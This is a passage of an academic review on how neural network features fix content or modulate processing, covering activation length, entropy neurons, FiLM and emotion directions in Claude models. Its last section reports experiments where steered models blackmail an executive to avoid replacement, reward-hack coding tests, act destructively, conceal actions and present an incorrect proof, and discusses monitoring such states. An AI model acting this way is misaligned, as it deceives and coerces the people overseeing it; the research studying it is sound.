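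length change: h′ = (1 ± δ/‖h‖) · h

rotation angle: θ = arccos(1 − δ² / (2‖h‖²))

If the activation's length ‖h‖ is 20 and δ is 5, the first change makes the length 15 or 25, and the second rotates the activation by about 14 degrees.

They applied these changes to every token in layers 8 to 15. They measured the model's loss (higher is worse) when predicting the next token in Wikipedia sentences, and how often it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in pairs such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". Without any change, the loss was 4.11 and the accuracy was 89.5 percent.

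| Distance δ | Added loss, rotation | Added loss, length | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.76 | 0.70 | 87.9% | 69.1% |
| 10 | 7.06 | 3.26 | 77.1% | 56.0% |
| 15 | 7.72 | 4.60 | 67.4% | 53.5% |

Rotation harmed general prediction far more than changes in length did, but changes in length harmed grammar far more than rotation did.

This crossover counts against equating length with gain. At a distance of 5, changing the activation's length reversed the model's preference in enough sentence pairs to lower its accuracy by 20 points. A gain on the final choice would have preserved the preference in every pair. LayerNorm removes a pure change of length wherever a component reads the activation, so the damage probably arises as it did in the faint cat example, when later updates are added to a running total that is too long or too short relative to them.

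The researchers suggest that length also carries information about grammar. Words deeper in a sentence's grammatical structure had slightly longer activations, with a correlation of 0.14. Randomly changing the lengths reduced this correlation to 0.04, while rotation left it at 0.13. But a random change of length will weaken any correlation with length, and rotation preserves length by design, so these results provide little evidence about whether the model uses the correlation. The correlation also accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in length.

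Disturbing an activation's length damaged grammar more than disturbing its direction, but probe results alone would have suggested that direction matters more. A probe for parts of speech scored 81.6 percent from direction alone, nearly as high as the 82.3 percent from the full activation, but only 29.7 percent from length alone, where chance was 16.7 percent.

To trace the damage, the researchers also reran the disturbed model with the attention outputs restored from a normal run. This undid 28.4 percent of the extra loss from rotation and 15.2 percent of the extra loss from length. Restoring the LayerNorm outputs instead undid 13.7 and 29.9 percent, respectively. This is a second crossover, but even the more effective repair for each kind of damage left about 70 percent of it.

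The pattern did not hold in other architectures. In OPT-1.3B, restoring attention helped more after changes in length than after rotation. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, small changes in length increased the loss about five times as much as rotation did. The experiment comes closest to a double dissociation between direction and length, but its results may hold only for the Pythia family.

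### Length and the next word

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, made more targeted changes in three larger models, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. The prompts asked which month comes a given number of months after a starting month. The researchers tried to change the answer by editing the token for the starting month, the token for the number of months, or the last token, from which the model predicts the answer.

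The ordinary edit shifted an activation by the difference between two average activations, such as those for March and May. The direction-only edit replaced the activation's direction with the average direction for the target and kept its original length. The length-only edit gave the activation the target's average length and left its direction unchanged.

| Edit | At an input token | At the last token |
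|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Works mainly in the first two thirds of the layers | Works mainly in the last third |
| Direction only | Fails in every layer | Works in late layers |
| Length only | Fails in every layer | Fails in every layer |

In late layers, then, direction determines the answer. Haim and McNamee found the same in Wikipedia text. The angle between two words' activations in late layers was related to how much the model's predictions differed. The ordinary distance between the activations, which also depends on their lengths, showed no stable relation. They conclude that length carries information about the word and its context that does not determine the prediction.

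Direction-only edits at the input tokens may have failed because they replace the activation's whole direction, which could erase other information that later layers need from that token. An ordinary edit adds one difference and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The erasure would matter less at the last token, where the model is about to use the activation for a single prediction. The failure doesn't show that the month was encoded in length, because length-only edits failed too.

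The failure of length-only edits is also compatible with the result on grammar. The Pythia experiment stretched or shrank every token over eight consecutive layers, whereas Haim and McNamee changed the length of selected tokens to the average for another month, which is a small change if those averages are similar.

They explain the role of length through the last step of the model, which turns the final activation into probabilities:

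probabilities = softmax(W · ‖h‖ · ĥ)

W holds the weights for each word, and ĥ is the activation h rescaled to length 1. The direction ĥ determines how the words rank. Without normalisation, the length ‖h‖ would be a pure gain, multiplying all the scores and making the distribution sharper or flatter. Models of this kind normalise the activation just before that step, so its overall length can't have this effect unless the network somehow bypasses the normalisation.

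### Neurons that regulate confidence

In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues studied certain neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 and other language models. These neurons have large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the score of any word. Earlier researchers had called them entropy neurons, because changing their activity alters the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words.

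The matrix that converts the final activation into word scores maps some directions almost to zero, about a dozen of 768 in the smallest GPT-2 model. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. Their output makes the activation longer, so normalisation divides all of it by a larger number, including the part that determines the word scores.

Suppose an activation has three numbers, and the model divides each by the activation's length. The score for "cat" is ten times the first result, and the score for "dog" is ten times the second. Neither score uses the third result directly.

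| Activation | Length | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 0.88 |
| (4, 3, 12) | 13 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.68 |

Adding 12 to the third number makes the model less confident without changing which word is most likely. Someone who measured only how each number contributes to the word scores would conclude that the third number does nothing.

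To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed single neurons at their average activity and measured the change in loss over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the ablation while holding the divisor in LayerNorm at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. Changing entropy neurons had a large effect on entropy but rarely changed the most likely word. The researchers found these neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and LLaMA 2.

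These neurons are the best candidates for modulating features in language models, partly because they are in the last layer. Elsewhere in a transformer, many components use the same activation, but after the last layer only the normalisation and the calculation of word scores remain. A claim about the neurons' role therefore needs to consider only this one use of their output. The claim is still limited, because if the model's software picks words at random according to their probabilities, a flatter distribution will produce different words more often, and those words become part of the input for the next prediction.

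Entropy neurons might also represent the model's own reliability. When a text repeats itself, models become very confident about how it will continue. Entropy neurons reduce that confidence, which limits the loss if the repetition breaks off. If their activity tracks how likely the model is to be wrong, and this explains why they reduce the loss, they meet Shea's condition for representing the model's reliability.

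Stolfo and colleagues also identified token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each word's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in ordinary text. This moves the output towards or away from the overall distribution of word frequencies, which models default to when they are uncertain. These neurons are less pure modulators than the entropy neurons because they change the scores of different words by different amounts. If "ocelot" scores only slightly higher than "cat", a shift towards frequent words can put "cat" first.

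### Trusting the prompt or stored knowledge

A feature can also modulate processing by controlling which of two contents a model uses. In 2024 Minder and colleagues gave language models a false statement, such as that Paris is in England, then asked where Paris is and instructed them to answer either from the text or from their own knowledge. After fine-tuning models on this task, they found a single direction in one layer of each model that controlled the choice. Changing the value along that direction switched the answer between "England" and "France". The same direction also worked in versions of the models without the fine-tuning.

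For the components that produce the country's name, this setting selects a route, like the cue that determined whether monkeys reported motion or colour. It doesn't represent either country, so if the false statement were about Rome, the same change would switch the answer between two other countries. But for a component that keeps track of the user's instructions, the same setting could represent the content "answer from the text".

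### Prompts that reweight shape and colour

Attention in the brain can increase a neuron's response without changing which stimulus it responds to most strongly. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) looked for a similar effect in Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL3, which process images and text together. If the text comes first, it can affect how the model processes the image.

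The images contained simple coloured shapes. The researchers computed a direction for each colour and shape from images without any text. They averaged the activations of all objects with that attribute and subtracted the average for all objects. They then measured how far an object's activation extended along the directions for its own shape and colour.

Compared with a prompt that merely described all the objects, a prompt to focus on shape increased the value for the object's shape much more than the value for its colour, and a prompt to focus on colour did the reverse. A prompt about the front one of two overlapping objects also raised the values for that object's shape and colour, though it mentioned neither attribute. In this test, the values for attributes absent from the image stayed near zero.

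In a direct comparison, the values for absent shapes were lower with the shape prompt than with the colour prompt. The researchers describe this as active suppression, but a simple gain on shape would have the same effect. Because they subtracted the overall average, an object with a positive value for "square" tends to have slightly negative values for the other shapes. Suppose the values are 5 for "square" and −1 for each of the other five shapes. A gain of 1.2 changes them to 6 and −1.2, so the values for absent shapes fall without any separate suppression.

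Such a gain changes the direction of the activation as well as its length. If a red square has 3 units of shape and 3 of colour at right angles to each other, doubling the shape part changes (3, 3) to (6, 3) and turns the activation by about 18 degrees, but the activation still represents a red square. An activation can therefore rotate without its content changing, and a change in its length can still affect later content.

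To test whether the model uses the reweighting, Song and colleagues asked about an object's colour or shape and froze that object's activations from a chosen layer onwards. This narrowed the gap between the scores for the correct attribute and the other object's attribute, even when they froze only the last layers. The model became less confident in the correct answer, as one would expect from a modulating feature. But freezing blocks every later change to those activations, including any unrelated to reweighting.

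The researchers also found a separate marker on the objects that a prompt asks about. A linear probe could read it in the middle layers, several layers before the reweighting began. They extracted a direction for the marker and added it to other objects or subtracted it from the marked ones. This had the intended effect on about 60 percent of counting questions and on nearly all questions about whether an object was present or where it was. The marker mostly transferred between tasks, and directions computed from simple shapes also worked on photographs.

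The marker's role depends on the question. When the model has to name the object to the left of a green circle, moving the marker to the object on the right makes the model name that one. The name still comes from the object's own activations, so the marker only selects which content to use. But when the model has to count green shapes, adding the marker to a blue cross can change the answer from 1 to 2. The marker seems to mean, for whatever component does the counting, that the cross is one of the things to count.

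## Networks in which each variable's role is known beforehand

When researchers steer or swap features in a trained language model, they infer each feature's role from the results and have no independent way to check the inference. They can know the roles beforehand in a network whose training task, architecture or weights they choose for that purpose. A method for separating features that fix content from features that modulate processing should succeed on such networks before anyone relies on it elsewhere.

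### Properties that the task did not need

In an early experiment, reported in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. A second version had only singular subjects, and a third had only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of ordinary pairs.

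They then trained probes on new sentences in which the property did vary. The table gives the probes' accuracy for a network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its internal states. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Property | Pretrained embeddings, ordinary pairs | Pretrained embeddings, property constant | Random embeddings, ordinary pairs | Random embeddings, property constant |
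|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Holding a property constant in training made almost no difference to how well a probe could read it. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which already reflected tense and number before this training began. But probe accuracy stayed above 50 percent even when the embeddings started as random numbers. The probes could not have succeeded by memorising words, because different words revealed the property in training and testing.

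The researchers selected the pairs automatically, and their labels agreed with those of the probing dataset only 88 to 89 percent of the time, so some sentences with the "wrong" tense or number probably remained. A second experiment avoids this problem by using artificial strings. The task was to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and the researchers inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks preserved less information about it.

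Ravichander and colleagues concluded that probes should not be used to identify what a model relies on, and recommended interventions as one alternative. Amnesic Probing used interventions in the same year and found a similarly unused property in BERT, the starts of phrases. A decodable feature can therefore have no role, so a test of methods needs to include unused properties as well as the two kinds of feature.

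### Questions that rescale image features

Engineers sometimes build modulation into a network on purpose. de Vries, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *Modulating early visual processing by language*, did this for a system that answers questions about pictures. They took a trained image network, froze its weights, and let the question change only the normalisation steps. For each feature F, their method, conditional batch normalisation, computes

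output = (γ + Δγ) · (F − mean) / √(variance + ε) + (β + Δβ)

The mean and variance come from many pictures. The scale γ and shift β stay fixed from the image network's original training, and a small added network computes the changes Δγ and Δβ from the question. The question can strengthen, weaken, reverse or shift a feature, but only in the same way at every position in the picture.

The system answered 60.8 percent of questions correctly, compared with 58.1 percent when it used the original image features. Retraining γ and β without making them depend on the question gave 59.0 percent, so most of the improvement came from that dependence.

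A made-up example shows why a probe might be able to read the question from the image features. Suppose a normalised feature is −1 for half the pictures and 1 for the other half, and one question scales it by 1 and another by 3. The feature's average is 0 under both questions, so the difference of means is zero. But image networks of this kind later set negative values to zero. The feature is then 0 or 1 under the first question and 0 or 3 under the second, and the averages are 0.5 and 1.5. With ten independent features like this, a probe that adds them up and uses a cut-off between 8 and 9 would identify the question 97 percent of the time. A shift would be readable even before negative values are set to zero, because it changes the average directly.

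This is an inference from the formula, not the result of a probing study. De Vries and colleagues provide some indirect support. They plotted the features for 1,000 picture-question pairs using t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together. The original features showed no grouping by type of answer, but the modulated ones formed three groups: yes or no, numbers, and everything else. The type of answer depends largely on how the question is worded. However, a plot is weaker evidence than a probe's score on unseen examples.

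Part of the inference is safe for a later system. *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) generalised the method by no longer requiring scaling and shifting to follow a normalisation step. Its network correctly answered 97.7 percent of questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects. The question reached the image-processing part only through scales and shifts, and the final classifier received only the resulting features. For the same picture, the classifier might have to answer "2" to one question and "brown" to another, so those features must contain enough information about the question to decide between them. It is less certain that a linear probe could recover the rest of the question.

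In the trained network, the scales carried most of this information. Replacing every scale with its average over the training set lowered accuracy by 65.4 points, while doing the same to the shifts lowered it by 1.0 point. But a network trained with all scales fixed at 1 still reached 95.9 percent accuracy, so shifts can carry the information when the scales are fixed during training.

Of these scales, 36 percent were negative, which reverses a unit's preferences, so not all of them are gains in the sense used so far. Perez and colleagues also trained a version with only positive scales, and it was still right 96.3 percent of the time. Even with only positive scales, each feature has its own scale, so the question can change the activation's direction as well as its length, as eye position does in the parietal cortex.

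The scales and shifts also have a structure that looks like content. The researchers took the scales and shifts for "How many cyan spheres are there?", added those for the same question about brown cubes and subtracted those for brown spheres. Using the result, the network could correctly count cyan cubes, a combination missing from its training pictures. On questions where this arithmetic applied, accuracy rose from 71.5 to 80.7 percent.

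The question selects which facts about the picture the network's colour and shape recogniser passes on. It also determines whether the classifier should answer with a number or a colour. A signal that an engineer designed as a modulator may therefore have another role in a later component.

Engineers still use this design. *A Unified Resolution-Conditioned Framework for Orthogonal Line-Scanning Image Fusion* (2026) applies it to a ratio that describes how the input images were degraded. It places the scaling after normalisation, so normalisation can't cancel it. The ratio is closer to a pure modulator than a question is, because it describes the condition of the images rather than what they show. But it could become content for a component that estimated image quality.

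### Counting through normalisation

Training can also give a quantity a scaling role that nobody designed. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, a 2026 preprint, Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol gave the value of a parent variable, plus or minus, and the other two gave the values of its children. Each child matched its parent with probability p, which was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the set of symbols.

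Suppose p is 0.8 and the model has not yet seen the parent. The correct probability that the parent is plus depends on the children:

| Children seen | Log odds of plus | Probability of plus |
|---|---|---|
| One plus | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| Two plus | 2.77 | 0.94 |
| One plus, one minus | 0 | 0.50 |

A second child that agrees with the first doubles the log odds, so the model has to track both the number of children observed and the value they support.

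Mohammadpour and Franke found a direction in the activations that carries the favoured value, but not the number of children. Attention roughly averages the children's vectors, so adding a second child with the value plus barely moves the activation along this direction. Children with opposite values cancel out. The number of children takes effect at the final normalisation step, which divides the activation by a measure of its size.

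This works because another part of the activation encodes which of the three variables have appeared. The vectors for the variables point in different directions and add up to zero, so the average of two is shorter than either alone. Suppose the favoured value contributes a length of 1, and the identity of the variables contributes a component at right angles to it, with length 3 after one child and 1.5 after two. The total length falls from 3.16 to 1.80. Dividing by this length raises the favoured value's contribution from 0.32 to 0.55, a factor of about 1.75. In the trained models, normalisation accounted for most of the increase in the log odds.

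For one set of symbols, each model failed to learn to predict the parent after seeing both children. It still became more confident after a second agreeing child, but by less than it should have. The activation's variance fell only 67 percent as much as it did for the other symbols, as one would expect if the divisor controls the increase in confidence.

The researchers then moved activations along the direction for the favoured value. This changed the log odds of the parent more after two children than after one, by the factor that the divisors predict. It also changed the prediction for the unseen child roughly as probability theory requires:

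P(child plus) − P(child minus) = (2p − 1) × (P(parent plus) − P(parent minus))

This is strong evidence that the direction fixes content about the parent. The evidence that the divisor accounts for the number of children is less direct, because the experiment changed the favoured value and let the rest of the activation determine the divisor. A direct test would swap the divisors of one-child and two-child activations while keeping everything else the same.

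The divisor can make "plus" more or less certain but can't turn it into "minus", so it only modulates predictions of the parent's value. It also carries the number of children seen, which is a fact about the input. If degrees of belief belong to the attitude, as Chalmers suggests, this number affects only the strength of the model's belief about the parent. If the probability is itself the content, the number helps fix that content.

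The direction of the part that encodes the variables determines which variable the model predicts next, and the length of that part helps determine how confident the model is about the variable's value. If a method classified this part as "content-fixing", the label would be correct for the first effect but would leave out the second.

A linear probe might miss it too. Within that part, the activation for both children lies roughly halfway between the activations for each child alone, so no straight cut-off separates one child from two by a wide margin, though the difference is much clearer in the activation's length.

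### Concept flags in a language model

Models with 4,051 parameters are much smaller than the language models people use. Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, put known variables into Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. They reserved 16 of the 3,072 numbers in each activation as flags for five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. Each flag was meant to be high when the model's reply required that concept and zero otherwise.

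The model was trained in two stages. The first stage wrote the correct values into the flags at every layer, so that the model could learn to use them. The second stopped supplying the values and penalised the model for writing incorrect ones. After training, the flags were reliable from the fifth layer onwards.

Changing the flags changed what the model wrote. When asked for a funny story with the flags for dogs and animals on, it wrote about a dog. With animals on and dogs off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. With dogs, animals and programming all on, it wrote about a dog that wanted to learn to code. But the flags probably act as instructions to later layers about what to write, much as the refusal direction acts as an instruction about how to respond. The stories don't show that forcing the dogs flag on makes the model represent the user as having mentioned dogs.

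Ye and Cui report that the model also relied less on its older ways of storing these concepts after training. Before training, probes with access to the whole activation identified the concepts with 82.3 percent accuracy on average. Afterwards, probes without access to the flags reached 71.9 percent. Accuracy for finance, which had no flag, fell only from 87.0 to 85.4 percent.

The concepts could thus still be partly decoded outside the flags. This would make the network a useful test for a method that claims to find the features a model uses, because the same concept can be read in two places and at least one of them controls the output. To find out whether the other does too, researchers would have to change the leftover information while holding the flags constant.

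### Benchmarks with known circuits

Several benchmarks use networks whose internal steps are known. The Tracr compiler turns short programs into transformer weights. One program computes what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". An MLP marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks. Compiled weights look unlike those of a trained model, so *InterpBench* (2024) trains networks to carry out the same steps with more natural weights. It contains 86 small transformers, each implementing only one algorithm, and scores methods on how well they find the components that carry it out.

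Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, added descriptions of what the components do. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, covers 84 of these networks and labels 163 components with one of five roles:

| Role | What the component does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the input at each position | 72 |
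| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example by counting | 32 |
| Indicator | Detects a property of one symbol | 15 |
| Router | Copies content to another position | 11 |

Language models ran experiments on the components and chose a role for each. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for always answering "mapper".

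None of the five roles covers gain, confidence or priority. A "router" is a component that moves content, not a variable that changes where the content goes, so it is not a modulating role, though its name may suggest one. A component that multiplies one signal by another is a "combiner" whether the second signal only strengthens the first or, like eye position, changes what the result is about. Khan and colleagues report that the earlier benchmarks in this line, including a larger one called MIB (2025), score methods on locating circuits. So even if a network in one of these benchmarks contains a modulating variable, a method gets no credit for recognising its role.

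Networks with built-in gain also exist outside these benchmarks. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) added gain modulation and six other mechanisms to small networks to see whether the networks would generalise sooner. Gain had a smaller or less consistent effect than the two most helpful mechanisms, which were regulating neuron activity and removing connections. Such networks could supply modulating variables for a benchmark, but Leon studied learning, not whether anyone could identify the variables' roles.

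### A test for telling the roles apart

The missing benchmark would contain variables of both kinds that probes can read equally well. The simplest version would give the four activations from the cat-and-dog network to two different networks. Network P is the original, which scores "cat" as h₁ − h₂. Network Q determines whether the picture is vivid by computing h₁ + h₂ − 6 and doubling the result if the animal is a cat.

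| Input | Activation in both networks | P's score for "cat" | Q's score for "vivid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, gain 1 | (3, 1) | 2 | −4 |
| Cat, gain 2 | (6, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| Dog, gain 1 | (1, 3) | −2 | −2 |
| Dog, gain 2 | (2, 6) | −4 | 2 |

In P, the animal determines the sign of the score and the gain determines its size, while in Q these roles are reversed. Any method that uses only the activations has to give the same answer for both networks, so it can be right about each variable in only one of them. It would classify exactly 50 percent of the variables in such pairs correctly, however accurate or selective its probes were.

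Methods that examine or change later layers could do better, and a benchmark would measure by how much. In larger networks, the benchmark's designers would have to adjust signal strength until linear probes read both kinds of variable with equal accuracy and selectivity at the tested layer. Otherwise a method could score well by labeling whichever variable is easier to read as "content".

The designers should also vary how the networks encode each role. Some content should depend on multiplication, as in gain fields, or on an activation's length, as in the recurrent networks that stored a symbol's position in the magnitude of its representation. Some modulating variables should add a vector instead of scaling one. Otherwise, a method could succeed by equating length with gain. Other networks should carry properties that no component uses, like the letter "c" in the experiment with strings.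 A method would then label each variable as "content-fixing", "modulating" or "unused" for each named reader. Guessing would be right a third of the time if the three labels were equally common.

The methods under test should not be used to decide each variable's correct role. If the designers assigned roles by swapping activations, interchange interventions would score best by definition. In a compiled network, the roles follow from the program and the weights. For a language model, Ye and Cui's training procedure suggests another option. Designers could reserve one flag for a topic and train a second to divide all the word scores by the same number, which makes the model less confident but keeps the words in the same order. They could confirm the second flag's role by changing its value and checking that the order stays the same, without knowing how the model carries out the division.

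## Emotion and self-monitoring readings in frontier models

Researchers don't know beforehand what role a feature plays in a commercial language model, but developers still publish readings of such features and suggest acting on them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) describe directions named after emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They suggest monitoring these directions while the model is in use. If "desperate" became very active, the developer could check the output more closely, pass the case to a person or intervene to calm the model. In *how emotions affect llms*, Stanford's Luo Lab comments that the same experiments suggest a kind of psychiatric monitoring could be useful for language models.

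Monitoring the "desperate" direction makes sense if the direction changes how the model weighs risks, because a high reading is then a warning whatever the text is about. If the direction only represents that a character in the text is desperate, the monitor would also flag the model for summarising a tragic novel.

### How the emotion directions were found

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 words for emotions. For each one, Sonnet 4.5 wrote twelve short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant who receives an eviction notice. To find each emotion's direction, they averaged the activations in its stories from the 50th token onwards, then subtracted the average over all 171 emotions. They also removed from each direction the main directions along which activations vary in neutral dialogues, to reduce the influence of unrelated features. Most of their results come from a layer about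 two thirds of the way through the model.

Barenholtz found that static word embeddings can also identify emotions in stories of this kind, so extracting emotion directions shows little by itself about how the model works. Other tests are harder to explain by vocabulary. In one, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol. The prompts differ by one digit, but the "terrified" direction was more active in late layers for the dangerous dose. The user expresses no fear in either version, so the direction seems to reflect how dangerous the situation is.

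Emotion readings taken at the marker that opens the model's reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the reply's emotional tone, compared with 0.59 for readings taken at the end of the user's message. At the marker, the directions therefore carry information about what the model is about to write as well as what it has read.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a direction that tracks the emotions of the Assistant, the character the model plays in a conversation. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and a nearly orthogonal set for the other speaker's. Both sets were much the same whether the speakers were a human and the Assistant or two people with generic names. They found no direction specific to the Assistant's emotions, though they can't rule out that one exists.

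The researchers also found no lasting emotional state. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something unrelated. The probe identified the correct emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 percent by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content, so the probe had probably learned quirks of its training data. A transformer may not need a lasting state, because attention can retrieve an emotion from earlier in the text whenever it becomes relevant.

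### What steering changed

In one experiment, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone. In a second experiment, the model has to write code that passes a set of tests. It can pass them all only by reward hacking, which means writing code that passes the tests without doing what the task intends.

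The table gives results for one blackmail scenario and one coding task. The steering vector was 5 percent as long as a typical activation.

| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" or towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks, reward hacking rose from about 5 percent with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70 percent with equally strong steering towards it. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made blackmail less common, so a general push towards negative emotion would not explain the blackmail results. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but at high strength the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage.

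The directions also affected which activities the model said it would prefer. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and converted the choices into Elo ratings. Adding the "blissful" direction to the tokens that described an activity raised its rating by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. For comparison, formatting data into tables and helping to defraud elderly people were about 800 points apart with no direction added.

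Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions", meaning that representations of emotion concepts cause the model to express itself and behave much as a person influenced by an emotion would. They do not claim that the model feels anything or that its mechanisms resemble those of a human brain. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also interprets the evidence as concerning emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, examines the word "functional" and asks what it would take for these states to serve the functions that emotions serve in people, which is a stricter standard than influencing the output.

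### Three readings of "desperate"

An active "desperate" direction could mean at least three things, and they lead to different expectations about steering.

| Reading | What the activity does | Expected effect of increasing it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Represents the idea of desperation | More words about desperation |
| Situation | Represents that someone has few options left | The model treats the situation as more hopeless |
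| State | Changes how the model processes whatever it represents | The model takes more risks but describes the situation as before |

On the first two readings the direction fixes content, and on the third it modulates processing.

The concept reading is too simple for late layers. When a user wrote that they were not feeling an emotion, the direction for that emotion was active at the emotion word in early layers but fell almost to zero in later ones, even though the text still named the emotion. The painkiller example also supports the situation reading, because a dangerous dose raised activation along the "terrified" direction without any mention of fear.

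The steering results fit more than one reading. When the model was steered towards "desperate" in the blackmail scenario, its reasoning became frantic, and it wrote that it would be destroyed within minutes and that a threat was its only chance. Steering could have caused this by making the situation seem more hopeless, or simply by promoting the vocabulary of desperation. The published example of reward hacking looks more like a change of state. With and without steering, the model noted that the last test was too slow to pass. The unsteered model concluded that the test was too strict, while the steered one searched for a trick without sounding desperate. But this compares only two transcripts, and a model can represent a situation as hopeless without writing that it is.

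The experiment on harmfulness and refusal suggests a better test. Researchers could steer the model towards "desperate" and then ask it whether the person in the scenario has any other options. If its answer changed, steering would have altered what the model represents about the situation. If only its decisions changed, the direction would look like a modulating feature. The rates of blackmail and reward hacking can't distinguish these cases because they measure only decisions.

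All three readings can also be true at once. One component might use the direction to select the next word, and another might use it to control whether the model keeps looking for an honest solution.

### Do the directions track situations instead?

Anthropic also used emotion directions in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report released with the model in 2026. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) describes two of the card's analyses and argues that another explanation fits them better.

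Peiris reports that, in one analysis of the model working as an agent, steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering towards negative emotions made the model deliberate more and act destructively less often. Steering towards personality traits such as perfectionism had the same effect as steering towards negative emotions.

The other followed the model through tasks it kept failing. The "desperate" direction rose with each failure and dropped when the model found a way forward, even if that was a reward hack. In one episode, the model had to prove something unprovable. "Desperate" fell when the model settled on a trivial version of the problem, rose briefly when it doubted that this would work, and then gave way to "hopeful" and "satisfied" as it presented an incorrect proof.

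Peiris suggests that the model represents features of situations that people describe in emotional language, such as how few options remain or whether an action can be undone. Stories about desperate people are mostly about people with few options, so a direction extracted from them would pick up the shortage of options even if the model had no representation of desperation.

A made-up example shows how such a direction could pass a steering test. Suppose the model represents a situation by two numbers, (p, c), where p is how few options remain and c is how serious a mistake would be. Stories about desperate people average (3, 1) and other stories average (1, 1). Researchers label the difference, (2, 0), "desperate", although it only measures p. A later component takes a shortcut if p − c is greater than 1.

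| Situation | Reading along "desperate" | p − c | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | 0 | No |
| (4, 2), the same after steering | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | Yes |

Steering along the direction makes the model take a shortcut, so the direction appears to cause this behaviour. But a monitor that reads only this direction can't distinguish the first situation from the third, where the model takes a shortcut without steering.

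Peiris supports her view with the steering results on Sonnet 4.5. Steering towards "desperate" increased reward hacking without any visible sign of desperation, while steering away from "calm" increased it and also produced capital letters and broken-off sentences. She argues that if desperation were driving the behaviour, the output should look desperate. This argument is weak, because a state can change decisions without changing vocabulary, and a modulating feature might do exactly that. In the blackmail scenario, steering towards "desperate" did make the model's reasoning visibly frantic. Peiris also writes that this steering changed the tone of the output but not the behaviour, which is the reverse of what Sofroniew and colleagues found for reward hacking.

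The incorrect proof does not count much against the emotional account either. People are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong, and we would expect a model about to present a confident answer to show readings that match the answer's tone.

Her point about perfectionism is stronger. If a personality trait and a negative emotion affect behaviour in the same way, they probably share some other factor, such as caution. Caution could be content, for example that mistakes here would have serious consequences, or it could be a modulating state that makes the model deliberate longer before acting. The effect on deliberation makes the second possibility worth testing, but Peiris's two hypotheses don't distinguish between the two.

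She also reports that one sparse autoencoder feature in the card, labelled "unsafe and risky code", had a similarity of about 0.13 to its ten nearest emotion directions. This suggests the emotion directions capture little of the feature, though all 171 together could capture more than any single one.

As a cross-check, Peiris proposes applying the emotion directions to episodes in which the model concealed what it was doing, which the card analyses only with autoencoder features and verbalisers. If the emotion readings stayed flat while those features were active, monitoring emotions alone would miss something important. She also proposes the reverse for the failed tasks, checking whether autoencoder features associated with reward hacking become active before "desperate" rises. If they did, the rise in "desperate" could not have started the model towards the hack.

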